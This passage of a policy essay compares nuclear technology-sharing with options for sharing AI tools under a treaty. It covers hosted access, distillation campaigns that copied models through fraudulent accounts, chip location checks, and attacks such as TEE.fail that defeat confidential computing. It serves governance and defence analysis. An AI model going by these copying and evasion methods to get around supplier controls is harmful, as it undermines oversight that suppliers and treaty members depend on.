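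The statistical evidence is also fragile. Hymans reports that Philipp Bleek's models supported neither Kroenig nor Fuhrmann, and that in some models, states that received civil assistance were less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek did not believe that aid could have prevented proliferation and suspected that he had left out an important variable. Alexander Montgomery got a similar result and took it more seriously.

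Competent researchers can reach opposite answers because there are so few cases. Miller counts seventeen weapons programmes since 1954, only seven of which produced a weapon, so classifying one or two countries differently can change the conclusion. Kroenig's result is still easier to believe than Fuhrmann's, because a state cannot make a nuclear weapon without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and sensitive assistance helps it make them.

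### Fuel-cycle projects at the IAEA

*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) examined aid from the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which earlier studies had ignored. Brown and Kaplow used data on the programme's projects since 1972 to test whether this aid was associated with the pursuit of nuclear weapons. They expected some of the aid to make a bomb cheaper to build, and weapons programmes therefore more likely.

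Consistent with that expectation, Brown and Kaplow found that projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle were a statistically significant and substantial factor in states' decisions to seek nuclear weapons. The agency stopped helping with enrichment and reprocessing in 1977, so later projects would have involved less sensitive work, such as finding and processing uranium.

A finding about fuel-cycle aid cannot show that the IAEA's medical and agricultural projects are harmless. Suppose a basic physics course leads a government to ask for help with uranium processing two years later. The uranium project would look like the cause of any weapons programme that followed, even though the course had made the project possible. Medical aid probably carries much less risk, because a radiotherapy machine is of little use in building a bomb, but that is a judgement about the technology and would need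 separate testing.

### Whether aid came before the weapons programme

A government that has secretly decided to build a bomb has a reason to ask the IAEA for help with uranium, in which case the weapons programme would have caused the aid. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing a country's decision about weapons with its circumstances in an earlier year. Miller does this in his own study by checking whether countries with power reactors start weapons programmes the following year.

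If aid made weapons programmes cheaper and so more likely, older aid projects should help predict which governments started one. If governments mainly sought aid after deciding to build a bomb, projects should cluster around the start of the programme, and older ones should be poor predictors.

A time lag only partly addresses the possibility that governments seek aid because they already want a bomb. It deals with a government that decides to build one and asks the IAEA for help a month later. But researchers date a programme from visible steps, such as a cabinet decision or work on equipment with no civil use, and a leader who wants a bomb might spend ten years collecting useful skills before taking any of them. The data would then wrongly show the aid coming before the ambition. Such a leader would still have benefited from the aid, so Brown and Kaplow's finding would remain a reason for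 caution even if it overstated how often aid leads governments to want a bomb.

### Uranium in Pakistan and North Korea

Ordinary geological help, such as finding uranium, can assist a weapons programme. A state that imports uranium usually has to accept inspections of it, whereas a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty can use its own ore as it likes. The IAEA helped Pakistan to find and mine uranium. Pakistan then had a domestic supply for its enrichment plant at Kahuta, and foreign suppliers had no say over how that uranium was used.

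Pakistan's government launched its weapons programme in January 1972, soon after losing a war with India, and its centrifuge designs came from Europe through the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. Later help with uranium may have made the programme easier to complete, but it could not have prompted the decision to start it. Pakistan is therefore better evidence that aid can speed up a programme than that it leads an uninterested state to start one.

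The IAEA also helped North Korea prospect for uranium. This was useful because the Yongbyon reactor ran on natural uranium. With its own ore, North Korea could fuel the reactor and produce plutonium without buying fuel abroad or learning to enrich uranium. It began building the reactor in about 1980 and did not formally tell the IAEA about it until 1992. Earlier surveys had already found uranium in the country, so the agency's contribution was probably modest.

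Inspectors also have less control at this stage. Full safeguards normally begin only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Until then, a mine supplying a power station looks much like one supplying a bomb program. A reviewer who saw only the title of a prospecting project would have had no grounds to object.

### India's test in 1974

India developed its weapons capability using a research reactor, later called CIRUS, that Canada agreed to supply in 1956. The United States provided the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not provide for international inspections, and the IAEA did not yet exist. CIRUS burned natural uranium, which India could obtain at home, and its used fuel contained plutonium well suited to weapons.

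Indian engineers, some trained in the United States, then built a reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay, which began separating plutonium in the mid-1960s. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied that it had broken its promise, since engineers still discussed using such explosions for mining and excavation.

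Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and exporting governments began the talks that created the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but they could not recover the reactor or the knowledge. India's own scientists built and ran the reprocessing plant, though without the CIRUS reactor they would have needed years longer to produce the plutonium. Hymans quotes the analyst Joseph Cirincione as saying of the Indian bomb, "We basically gave it to them," which underrates those scientists' work.

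India's case supports Fuhrmann on the risks of seemingly harmless assistance, because suppliers considered help such as a research reactor and foreign training safe. It is weaker evidence about what happens under strict inspection, which India's suppliers had not required.

### Power reactors

Miller's reply concerns nuclear energy programmes, which he defines as power reactors in operation or under construction. He concludes that these programmes raise the risk of detection and make sanctions costlier, and that these political obstacles roughly cancel out the technical help. He leaves out research reactors, training and most IAEA projects, so his results cannot directly refute Fuhrmann or Brown and Kaplow.

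He compared countries with and without energy programmes from 1954 to 2000. The acquisition figures in the table run from 1954 to when he was writing, and the sanctions figures begin in 1945.

| Outcome | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only operating reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Annual chance of starting one, also counting reactors under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |
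| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of pursuing weapons in which the country was under US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

Miller acknowledges the awkward result in the second row. When he counts reactors under construction, countries with an energy programme started weapons programmes at two and a half times the rate of other countries. The p-value was 0.10, so a difference at least this large would appear about one time in ten if energy programmes had no effect.

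Countries with nuclear energy programmes tended to be richer and more industrialised. When Miller adjusted for income and industrial capacity, their odds of starting a weapons programme were only about 40 percent higher, and the difference was far from statistically significant. Industrial capacity itself multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller ran nine models, combining three measures of an energy programme with three sets of controls. Seven of the nine estimates were negative, and none was significant at the usual 95 percent level.

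These models rest on very few cases. The published rates imply four new weapons programmes among countries with an energy programme and eleven among the others. One of the four is presumably Iran, where construction of the Bushehr reactor had stopped by the time weapons work began. Without Iran, the p-value rises to 0.26 even before any adjustment for wealth. A rough calculation from all fifteen cases gives a range for the true effect from a slight reduction in the odds of starting a weapons programme to an eightfold increase.

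Miller concedes that his tests have limited statistical power, but points out that most of his estimates are small and negative, whereas the conventional view predicts a large positive effect. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that power reactors routinely lead to bombs, but it does not rule out a moderate increase in risk, which would matter to a supplier deciding whether to help a particular threatened state.

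The figures on acquisition are equally sensitive to how cases are classified. Miller places North Korea among the countries without an energy programme because it had no working power reactor. Counting it in the other group, because of the reactors begun under the Agreed Framework, would make the success rates 50 percent with an energy programme and about 29 percent without. Other researchers' lists of weapons programmes show little or no advantage for countries with energy programmes, whichever group North Korea is in.

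### Detection and the cost of sanctions

The evidence on detection comes from sixty declassified American assessments of fifteen countries. A nuclear energy programme made analysts much less likely to underestimate a weapons project, but hardly more accurate overall. They were right about a third of the time with or without one, and where there was a power reactor they more often overestimated progress instead of underestimating it. Overestimates still help to deter cheating, though they could also lead to sanctions against a country that had done less than its accusers believed. Governments choose what to declassify, so they may have kept some of the worst misses secret.

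A state with no nuclear energy programme to watch can pursue weapons in secret, as Iraq did. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there and judged that Iraq would need a foreign reactor, preferably a large power reactor, to be able to make weapons by the 1990s. Iraq instead worked on enrichment, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the work.

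Sweden is Miller's best example of dependence. Its energy programme began in the late 1940s partly as a way to make plutonium for weapons. But its reactors used American heavy water, which Sweden had agreed to use for peaceful purposes. By 1963 Swedish officials had also concluded that light water reactors would be cheaper. These needed enriched fuel from the United States, which required inspections and kept the price low to encourage such choices. A weapons programme would now have put Sweden's electricity plans at risk, so the growing energy programme became a reason not to build a bomb. Sweden had other reasons to give up the idea as well.

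Taiwan's officials reasoned similarly in 1977. At a meeting on American demands, most said that Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. This is some of the clearest evidence that losing civil technology can matter to a government considering a bomb, although Taiwan also depended on American protection. The IAEA's projects were too small to have that effect.

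Dependence on foreign suppliers fails to restrain a state's weapons work when those suppliers have other priorities. India and Pakistan both used energy programmes to justify plants that made material for weapons. American intelligence generally judged their progress correctly or overestimated it, and the United States imposed sanctions in the late 1970s, then waived them for geopolitical reasons. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions to continue because of apartheid whether or not they stopped their weapons work.

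### Yugoslavia's scientists

Hymans argues that aid can damage a weapons effort by giving scientists better career options. Those who study abroad, publish papers and meet foreign colleagues have reputations to protect, and a secret bomb project offers them little and keeps them from publishing for years. Some will object to the project, and others will take jobs abroad. A developing country with only a few first-rate physicists might not be able to replace them.

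He tested the idea on Josip Broz Tito's Yugoslavia because it received a lot of nuclear aid in the 1950s and 1960s, when controls were weak. The Soviet Union supplied a 6.5-megawatt research reactor and its fuel. The United States provided another reactor and $150,000 of equipment for a laboratory to extract plutonium. From 1962, Norwegian engineers taught the Yugoslavs how to reprocess fuel, and in 1966 scientists at the Vinča institute near Belgrade separated their first small quantities of plutonium. By Brown and Kaplow's criteria, this was about the most dangerous kind of aid.

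Many of the most talented Yugoslavs had meanwhile used foreign fellowships to leave. Most of the 440 scientists trained abroad during the 1950s came home, but many did so because they had no good job offers in the West. In 1964 Slobodan Nakićenović, who ran the nuclear programme day to day, left to become director of safeguards at the IAEA. By 1968 about a fifth of Vinča's scientific staff were working abroad.

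Tito ordered his scientists to build a bomb in 1974, a few weeks after India's test. Ivo Šlaus, a physicist who attended the meeting, thought the order was probably a diplomatic bluff, and he left within a month for a research post at a naval laboratory in Washington. The project formally continued until 1987 but achieved almost nothing.

Hymans attributes the failure of Yugoslavia's programme mainly to bad management. Its budget was halved in 1966, and the government had begun to open its borders at about the same time, so many scientists would have left even without foreign aid. But he argues that foreign connections made the decline faster and harder to reverse. The personal histories make this plausible, though one country is not enough to show how often it happens.

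India is the obvious counterexample. Hymans thinks it had enough scientists to withstand the emigration, and a well-run programme that kept many of the best. He suspects Yugoslavia was more typical of developing countries, but admits that establishing this would take more case studies. A supplier should not rely on the brain drain to make training in reprocessing safe, especially since losing scientists also harms the recipient's universities and industry.

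Hymans' argument suggests that how a supplier delivers help can matter as much as the subject of that help. A fellowship at a foreign university gives a scientist colleagues and an alternative career, while equipment sent to a closed institute builds capacity without providing either. Statistical studies that count both simply as assistance would miss this difference.

### Why the studies disagree

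Miller's and Fuhrmann's studies disagree partly because they categorise countries differently. Miller lists seven countries that sought nuclear weapons without an energy programme: Australia, China, Egypt, Iraq, Israel, Libya and Syria. In Fuhrmann's data, all but China and Israel signed nuclear power agreements but never began a reactor. Depending on when these five countries signed, the same weapons programmes could count as evidence against aid in Fuhrmann's study and in favour of power reactors in Miller's.

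Miller suggests both findings could be correct. A small project or a training agreement can pass on useful knowledge without attracting much attention, and a government can lose that help with little harm. A power programme also passes on knowledge, but it brings inspectors, foreign contracts and a need for fuel. Brown and Kaplow add that the subject of a small project matters, with uranium and fuel processing the main concern. For a supplier, a small project close to weapons work may be the worst kind of assistance, since it helps a covert weapons effort and provides almost no leverage against it.

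The recipient's motive affects which technology it asks for. French officials chose gas-graphite reactors because these could make weapons-grade plutonium without foreign supplies, and they used them to produce both electricity and plutonium for bombs. Sweden wanted cheap power more than fuel independence, so it accepted dependence on American fuel. A government that insists on technology it can run alone may simply value its independence, as many former colonies do, but a supplier would be reckless to ignore the possibility that it wants weapons. Fuhrmann's finding about threatened states also suggests that the recipient's motive matters.

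Better monitoring gives suppliers more time to respond, but they must also be willing to act. India's suppliers had no inspectors at the CIRUS reactor in 1974. They knew much more about the later Indian and Pakistani programmes but let both continue.

Aid could have spread the ability to build a bomb without spreading bombs. Miller cites data from Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach showing that twenty-one countries developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and fifteen of them had nuclear energy programmes. He credits the threat of discovery and sanctions for much of their restraint. If he is right, those states still have much of the capability, and their restraint depends on other governments continuing to watch them and being ready to act.

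## Ways to share a tool while keeping control of it

Canada could not take back the reactor it had supplied to India. A supplier of AI tools has more choice about what it hands over. It could give another country money, finished results such as a vaccine design, answers from a model on the supplier's own computers, supervised chips, a copy of the model's weights, or lessons in how to train a model. These options are listed in order of how much AI capability a country would keep if it left the treaty, from least to most.

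### Money and finished results

Cash is the easiest benefit to stop. A leading state could tax its AI companies' profits and pay the proceeds into an international fund, which would send instalments to each member's treasury. Dennis and colleagues also suggest giving countries shares in AI companies. The supplier can inspect the recipient's accounts and withhold the next instalment after a breach, but it has little control over how the recipient uses the money of its own that the aid frees up. A government that receives $50 million for clinics can move $50 million of its own from clinics to chips, and its accounts will still show that the aid was spent on clinics.

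The supplier can run the tool itself and deliver a finished result. A health ministry might send the genetic sequence of a local virus, and the supplier's scientists would generate vaccine candidates, test them and return the best one with manufacturing instructions. An electricity company could send its control software and get back a repaired version.

The supplier knows what the country asked for and received, but not what happens to it afterwards. It cannot recall a vaccine design, though it can refuse the next request. Copying a vaccine design usually does no harm, and neighbouring countries benefit if it spreads to them. A software repair is riskier to share, because anyone who compares the old program with the new one can work out what the flaw was and attack computers that still have it.

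A single result reveals very little about the tool that produced it, so results are fairly safe to share. They are also less attractive to the recipient than the tool itself, because local scientists would have to wait for a foreign laboratory to handle their requests and would gain no experience using the tool.

### Hosted access

With hosted access, the model stays on the supplier's computers and people abroad use it over the internet. When a scientist sends a request, the supplier's software checks the account, screens the request, runs the model, screens the answer, sends it back and keeps a record. The supplier can read everything users send and receive, unless it has agreed not to, and it can close an account in seconds.

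A supplier can also restrict a country's access without cutting it off. *Sharing the AI Windfall* mentions offering an older generation of the model, slowing it down and limiting how many copies a recipient can run at once. The supplier could slow a country's service over a late declaration, and reserve full disconnection for something like a covert training run.

Users can divert hosted access by selling their logins or passing answers to people the supplier would have turned away. Renting out raw computing power is riskier, because a customer could use the hardware to train its own model. The supplier can look for signs of training in power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that recognised AI training from such signs with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

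*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments promote cloud access and limit direct sales of chips to small buyers, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres that states can track. In low-income countries, however, poor internet access would limit who could use a hosted tool. Only 37 percent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues, so the tool would reach a research institute in the capital long before it reached a rural clinic.

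### Copying a model through its answers

A country disconnected from the tool can't get new answers, but it keeps the ones it already has. Its hospitals still have the drugs they developed, and its scientists remember which questions led to good designs. It may also have saved enough answers to train a replacement.

In distillation, developers ask a strong "teacher" model many questions, keep the best answers, and adjust the weights of a weaker "student" model until it gives similar answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

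Training one model on another's answers can take little data. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples for Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If each example contained 2,000 tokens (word fragments), one pass through the data would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is a thousandth of the amount at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval, so a limit on computation would not catch it. However, Qwen2.5-72B was already a capable model, and its earlier training had taken far more computation.

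Companies have also copied on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, although Anthropic does not sell access in China. Anthropic detected the campaign by one of them, MiniMax, while it was still under way, but MiniMax alone accounted for more than 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

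In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made a broader accusation, naming six firms and describing large savings in time and money. Anthropic and the American government both have an interest in blaming copying for China's progress. People familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Reuters also notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, or remove the need for advanced chips.

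Ordinary account checks do not prevent copying, and technical defences have done poorly. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested ways of changing a model's answers to make them less useful for training. Rewording the answers had almost no effect on the "student", the model trained on them. Corrupting them made the student worse at conversation but not at specific tasks. These tests used closely related models and one level of attacker, so other combinations might give different results. Companies also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning and show users a summary, but *The Distillation Game* (2026) found that students could learn a useful amount from the summaries alone. Copiers do not need their own accounts either. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign buyers have purchased records of conversations that other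 people held through legitimate accounts.

The three agencies advise AI companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect copying. This would be a bad rule for a technology-sharing bargain. A hospital that could not tell correct answers from altered ones would have to distrust them all, and if the supplier wrongly suspected it of copying, the altered answers could harm patients. A supplier that suspects copying should refuse openly and give the user a chance to explain.

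All this evidence concerns general models, and a specialised tool might be harder to copy. A protein-design tool returns sequences that may or may not work, so a copier would have to make and test many of them to learn which to imitate. But scientists publish many protein-design methods, which would give the copier a good starting model to train on the tool's outputs.

A copy also falls behind if the supplier keeps improving the original. The supplier's leverage then comes from the gap between the two.

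### Supervised computing on the recipient's soil

Many governments would rather have the computers in their own country. The supplier could ship chips to a declared data centre, where inspectors would record the serial numbers and install cameras, and the operator would declare what the chips were doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the controls on such a facility into checks on running chips, audits of declared training runs, limits built into the hardware, advance approval of jobs, and gathering chips into monitored buildings, which makes the other controls possible. In the MIRI draft, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips so they could tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope tamper-resistant features in the chips would later allow fewer inspections.

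If the host government expels the inspectors, it still has the chips, and withholding repairs and replacements takes effect slowly. Engineers have therefore proposed building controls into the chips.

The most advanced of these controls checks where a chip is by having a trusted server send it a signal and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres from the server. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think that regulators could introduce this within about a year at fairly low cost, and could follow up suspicious results with inspections. They also suggest asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips.

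Inspections alone can fail. American prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro sent servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

American politicians and companies moved quickly on tracking the location of AI chips in late 2026. Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately assured him tracking was feasible, although the company's industry association had publicly called the proposed rules "potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Shortly before Congress questioned its chief executive in early December, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use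 its tracking technology (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). That week, congressional leaders agreed to put the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking, into the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress had not yet passed the bill.

A chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing, and controls on use are much less advanced than controls on location. Under offline licensing, a chip would stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its licence, so a supplier that controlled the licences could shut down a distant data centre by not renewing them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that current chips lack this feature and that engineers could add it only to those that already have suitable firmware, the software built into the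 chip.

Another proposal would have the chip count its own operations and stop at a limit. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari thinks a determined owner could tamper with them. He cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work started now, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Until then, a supplier would have to rely on inspectors and withholding new chips.

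Private computation is meant to let a recipient run a model on its own data without showing the data to the supplier or being able to copy the model's weights. Some recent chips, including the H100, can keep data encrypted outside a protected area and produce a signed certificate showing which software they are running. A supplier could in principle send encrypted weights to a data centre in Kenya, where the chips would decrypt them only for an approved program.

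This protection is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. They extracted the secret keys behind such certificates by attaching less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory, and could then make an unprotected machine look protected. Software that computes directly on encrypted data would avoid the problem, but it remains far too slow for large models.

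Ansari argues that chip controls need only reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, rather than make it impossible. This is a sensible standard for detecting forbidden training, which may take weeks or months and gives inspectors time to respond. It is much less useful for protecting weights, because a thief can copy them in hours and the supplier would learn of the broken seal too late to stop the theft.

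### Weights and training know-how

A supplier that shares a model's weights sends a file, which the recipient loads onto its own chips. After that, the supplier cannot see how the model is used unless the recipient admits inspectors, and the supplier can withhold only updates and technical support. The recipient can copy the file, remove the model's safeguards or train the model further for other purposes.

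Belfield suggests a compromise in which the supplier gives the model to one licensed organisation in each participating country. That organisation would adapt the model to local needs and offer hosted access to the country's citizens. Inspectors would watch for copying and dangerous modifications, much as they watch nuclear power plants for the diversion of material. Copying would be harder to detect than diversion, though, because a copied file leaves nothing missing from an inventory.

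Knowledge of how to train models stays with a country longest. The supplier's engineers might run courses, share training code and data, and supervise foreign students as they build a small model. They can see who attends and what the students build in class. They can cancel future courses, but they can't take back what students have already learned, and a student could join a banned project without taking any documents. The recipient can also lose the knowledge when trained people move abroad. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. They also note that skills are of limited use without enough chips, so a supplier could teach more freely if it controlled chips well.

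| Form | What the supplier can see | How the supplier stops it | How it can leak | What a leaver keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Accounts and audits | Withholds the next payment | Frees the state's own money for chips | Money already paid |
| Finished results | The request and the result | Refuses new requests | Repairs reveal software flaws | Every result |
| Hosted access | Requests, answers and volume | Closes accounts | Shared logins; training on answers | Answers, skills and perhaps a partial copy |
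| Supervised computing | Declared jobs, inspections and chip locations | Withdraws approval, parts and new chips | Disguised training; seizure of the site | The chips, unless a lock disables them |
| Weights | Almost nothing without inspectors | Withholds updates | Copying and retraining | A working model |
| Training know-how | Attendance and coursework | Cancels further teaching | Staff join other projects | The ability to build new models |

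### Nuclear fuel without enrichment

Nuclear suppliers faced a similar choice between selling a country reactor fuel and helping it enrich uranium to make its own. Three arrangements were meant to make buying fuel attractive enough that countries would not enrich uranium themselves.

The IAEA keeps a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Oskemen in Kazakhstan, about enough to fill one large power reactor. Governments and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, gave $150 million to set it up, and the uranium arrived in 2019. A member state can buy from the reserve at the market price if a political dispute or another exceptional event has interrupted its normal supply and it has no unresolved safeguards problem.

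No country is known to have used the bank, but commercial suppliers have generally been reliable, and the bank can be useful as insurance even if it is never used. There is no good evidence that it has persuaded any country to give up enrichment. Countries do not have to promise this to use the bank, because many developing countries would have opposed such a condition. Even without it, Brazil, Argentina and South Africa were among six countries that abstained when the IAEA's Board approved the bank in 2010.

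Under a 2005 agreement, Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor and takes it back after use, so Iran does not need to enrich uranium for the reactor or permanently keep the plutonium in the used fuel. The reactor has supplied electricity since 2011, and inspectors have not reported any diversion of its fuel to weapons. But the used fuel has to cool for years before anyone can transport it, so a large amount is in Iran at any given time. The agreement also did not stop Iran from enriching uranium at other sites, which Iran justified by arguing that it could not rely on foreigners for future fuel.

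The United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest terms. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, it made a legally binding promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its territory. If it broke this promise, the United States could end cooperation and demand the return of what it had supplied. The agreement cleared the way for four South Korean reactors that use some American technology. All four were operating commercially by September 2024, and they produce about a quarter of the country's electricity.

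This is the closest nuclear parallel to a tool-only treaty, and it worked for the Emirates, which wanted a lot of electricity quickly, had no enrichment industry to protect and relied on the United States for security. Taiwan accepted a similar ban when it renewed its American agreement in 2014. Jordan and Saudi Arabia refused, and Vietnam made only a non-binding statement that it intended to buy its fuel.

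Few other states made the same promise because it meant giving up an option that Article IV appears to protect, and some could buy reactors elsewhere without making it. A state with a hostile neighbour may also value the option to enrich more than cheap fuel. The Emirates worried about accepting less than their neighbours, and obtained the right to ask for new terms if Washington gave another Middle Eastern state a better deal. Lagging states in an AI treaty would probably want the same clause. It would help persuade the first ones to sign, but they could then ask for any better terms later offered to a difficult state.

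The European uranium enrichment company Urenco's centrifuges operate in the United States as a "black box", so the staff who run the plant cannot see how the machines work. Sealing an AI model's weights on chips in the recipient state would follow the same principle. However, the American plant has a friendly host and guards on site, and a supplier could not count on either in a state it thought might defect.

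### A health ministry's protein-design tool

Suppose a country with many deaths from snakebite wants proteins that block cobra venom. In 2025, researchers at the University of Washington and their colleagues reported that proteins designed with AI had protected mice from a lethal snake toxin, so the aim is realistic. The health ministry applies to use a superhuman protein-design tool, which stays on a host's computers abroad.

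The host first checks who owns the laboratory that the ministry has nominated and whether its past work fits the project, much as Avellar and Grunewald propose checking a chip buyer's stated purpose against its real business. Six scientists each receive a personal login and a physical security key. The agreement names the toxins they will study and allows them 5,000 designs a month.

For every request, the host records the scientist, the target protein and the designs returned. Two thousand designs against three cobra toxins would look normal, but fifty thousand against hundreds of unrelated proteins could mean that someone was collecting data to train a copy of the tool. Anthropic detected copying of its models through a different pattern, huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few valuable skills, so the host would have to work out what copying looks like for each tool.

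The scientists have to upload the structure of a deadly toxin, so the project would soon test the host's safety filter. A crude filter would reject the upload. A human reviewer who had read the project file could approve a protein that sticks to the toxin and blocks it, but refuse a request to make the toxin more stable. Scientists who are refused should be told which rule applies and how to appeal, and a reviewer should answer within a day or two. A slow process would push good scientists towards tools with no filter.

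Once a year, auditors would choose 50 designs from the laboratory's DNA orders and ask to see the notebooks and samples for each. They would start from the orders because scientists never make most of the designs such a tool produces, so a design without samples proves nothing. The auditors would also compare the orders with the tool's log. A protein that the laboratory made but the tool never designed might be ordinary research or might have come from a copied model.

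If the auditors find that one scientist lent a login to a military institute, the host disables the login and traces every request made with it to the people responsible. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes this response to misuse of AI research systems. If the government had approved the misuse, the host might suspend the whole country's access. But the ministry would keep the antivenom and every other design it had already received, and would lose only help with future diseases.

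A design tool gives its supplier less leverage over a government than its medical value suggests, because the government gets most of that value early and keeps it even if access ends. A tool that an electricity grid uses every hour to balance supply and demand gives the supplier much more leverage, because its answers are useless a day later. Cutting off the grid tool by mistake would also do more damage.

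### Dependence, surveillance and a multinational host

The same records that help auditors catch misuse would let a supplier spy on its users. A sudden burst of requests about an unfamiliar virus could reveal an outbreak before the government had announced it. Requests from a foreign laboratory could reveal which drugs it was developing, which a pharmaceutical company would pay well to know. A government might reasonably refuse to put its best research on another country's computers, or to let its electricity grid depend on them.

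Private computation could hide the content of requests, but the host would then be unable to screen them for danger or notice copying. An automatic filter inside the protected area would help, and human reviewers would see only the requests it flagged. The recipient would still have to trust the filter, and experts from both sides would need to inspect its code. A licensed national organisation of the kind Belfield describes would keep more of the records in the recipient's country, but it would also put the weights there.

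Another answer is for several governments to run the data centre jointly, so that no single supplier could read its records or close an account. Dennis and colleagues suggest shared pools of computing power modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of its machines. Urenco, which has supplied enriched uranium for about fifty years, is a closer precedent. Britain and the Netherlands own two-thirds of it, German energy companies own the rest, and a treaty between the three countries governs its technology.

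A joint venture can also leak technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan after seeing them at a Dutch subcontractor in the 1970s. A multinational AI host would employ people from many countries, including some whose governments wanted the model's weights. It could reduce the risk of theft by letting very few employees handle the weights and requiring two people from different countries to approve any transfer. But most members' engineers would then work on the building and the accounts and learn little about the model.

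Members of a multinational AI host would also depend on whichever government controlled the police, electricity and internet cables at its site. Iran bought a stake in Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France, but never received any enriched uranium from it after relations broke down in the 1980s. The members could set up a second site in another country so that neither local government could stop the service alone. But each extra site would need another copy of the weights, which would create another target for theft.

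Voting rules involve a similar compromise. One ally could protect a violator if disconnecting a country required unanimity. But if the United States could act alone, a multinational host would offer other states little more security than an American company. A reasonable rule might let any major supplier suspend a service for two weeks after presenting evidence, and require a two-thirds vote to extend the suspension. The suspension would have to start at once, or a state accused of cheating could use the delay to save as many answers as possible.

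A cheaper protection for countries worried about being cut off for political reasons could follow the model of the fuel bank. The multinational host could keep an older version of each important tool, with enough computing power to run it, for any member that lost its normal supply. As with the bank, eligibility would depend on whether an international agency found that the member had complied, regardless of the original supplier's view. A compliant country that lost the newest version in a political dispute could then still run its hospitals, while a state that broke the treaty would lose access to both versions. Private developers would have to hand over valuable weights, and most would probably refuse unless their governments paid them or required it by law.

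## What a state could do with a shared superhuman tool

Identity checks, logs and audits cost money and slow scientists down, so suppliers should reserve strict controls for tools that could do serious damage. The IAEA made a similar distinction between reprocessing and radiotherapy.

A shared tool could help a state build the general system that the treaty bans, or it could help with something else dangerous, such as an attack on a neighbour's power grid. A protein-design tool is almost useless for training a general system, but a government could use it to help develop a biological weapon. A treaty body that looked only for help with general AI would approve that tool.

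### Weather and medical diagnosis

Suppliers could safely give away the weights of a weather model, which uses recent measurements of the atmosphere to predict the next few days' weather. Armed forces use forecasts to plan flights and landings, but they can already get good ones from national weather services. The model also wouldn't help a state train a general system, beyond the experience its operators gain in running AI chips.

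A weather tool gives a supplier little leverage. Google DeepMind published the weights of its GraphCast weather model in 2023, so a state that lost access to a similar tool could download a replacement. Poor countries are more likely to lack rain gauges, computers and a way to warn villages, and a supplier could make continued help with those conditional on compliance with the treaty.

Software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays is about as safe. A government could abuse the medical records it collects, but it could do that without the software. The risk changes if a health ministry asks for an assistant that can discuss symptoms, read doctors' notes and explain a treatment. Such an assistant is probably a general language model with a medical interface, and anyone who held its weights could use it for other purposes. A supplier should therefore classify a diagnostic tool by what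 the underlying model can do, not by its label.

### Protein and genome design

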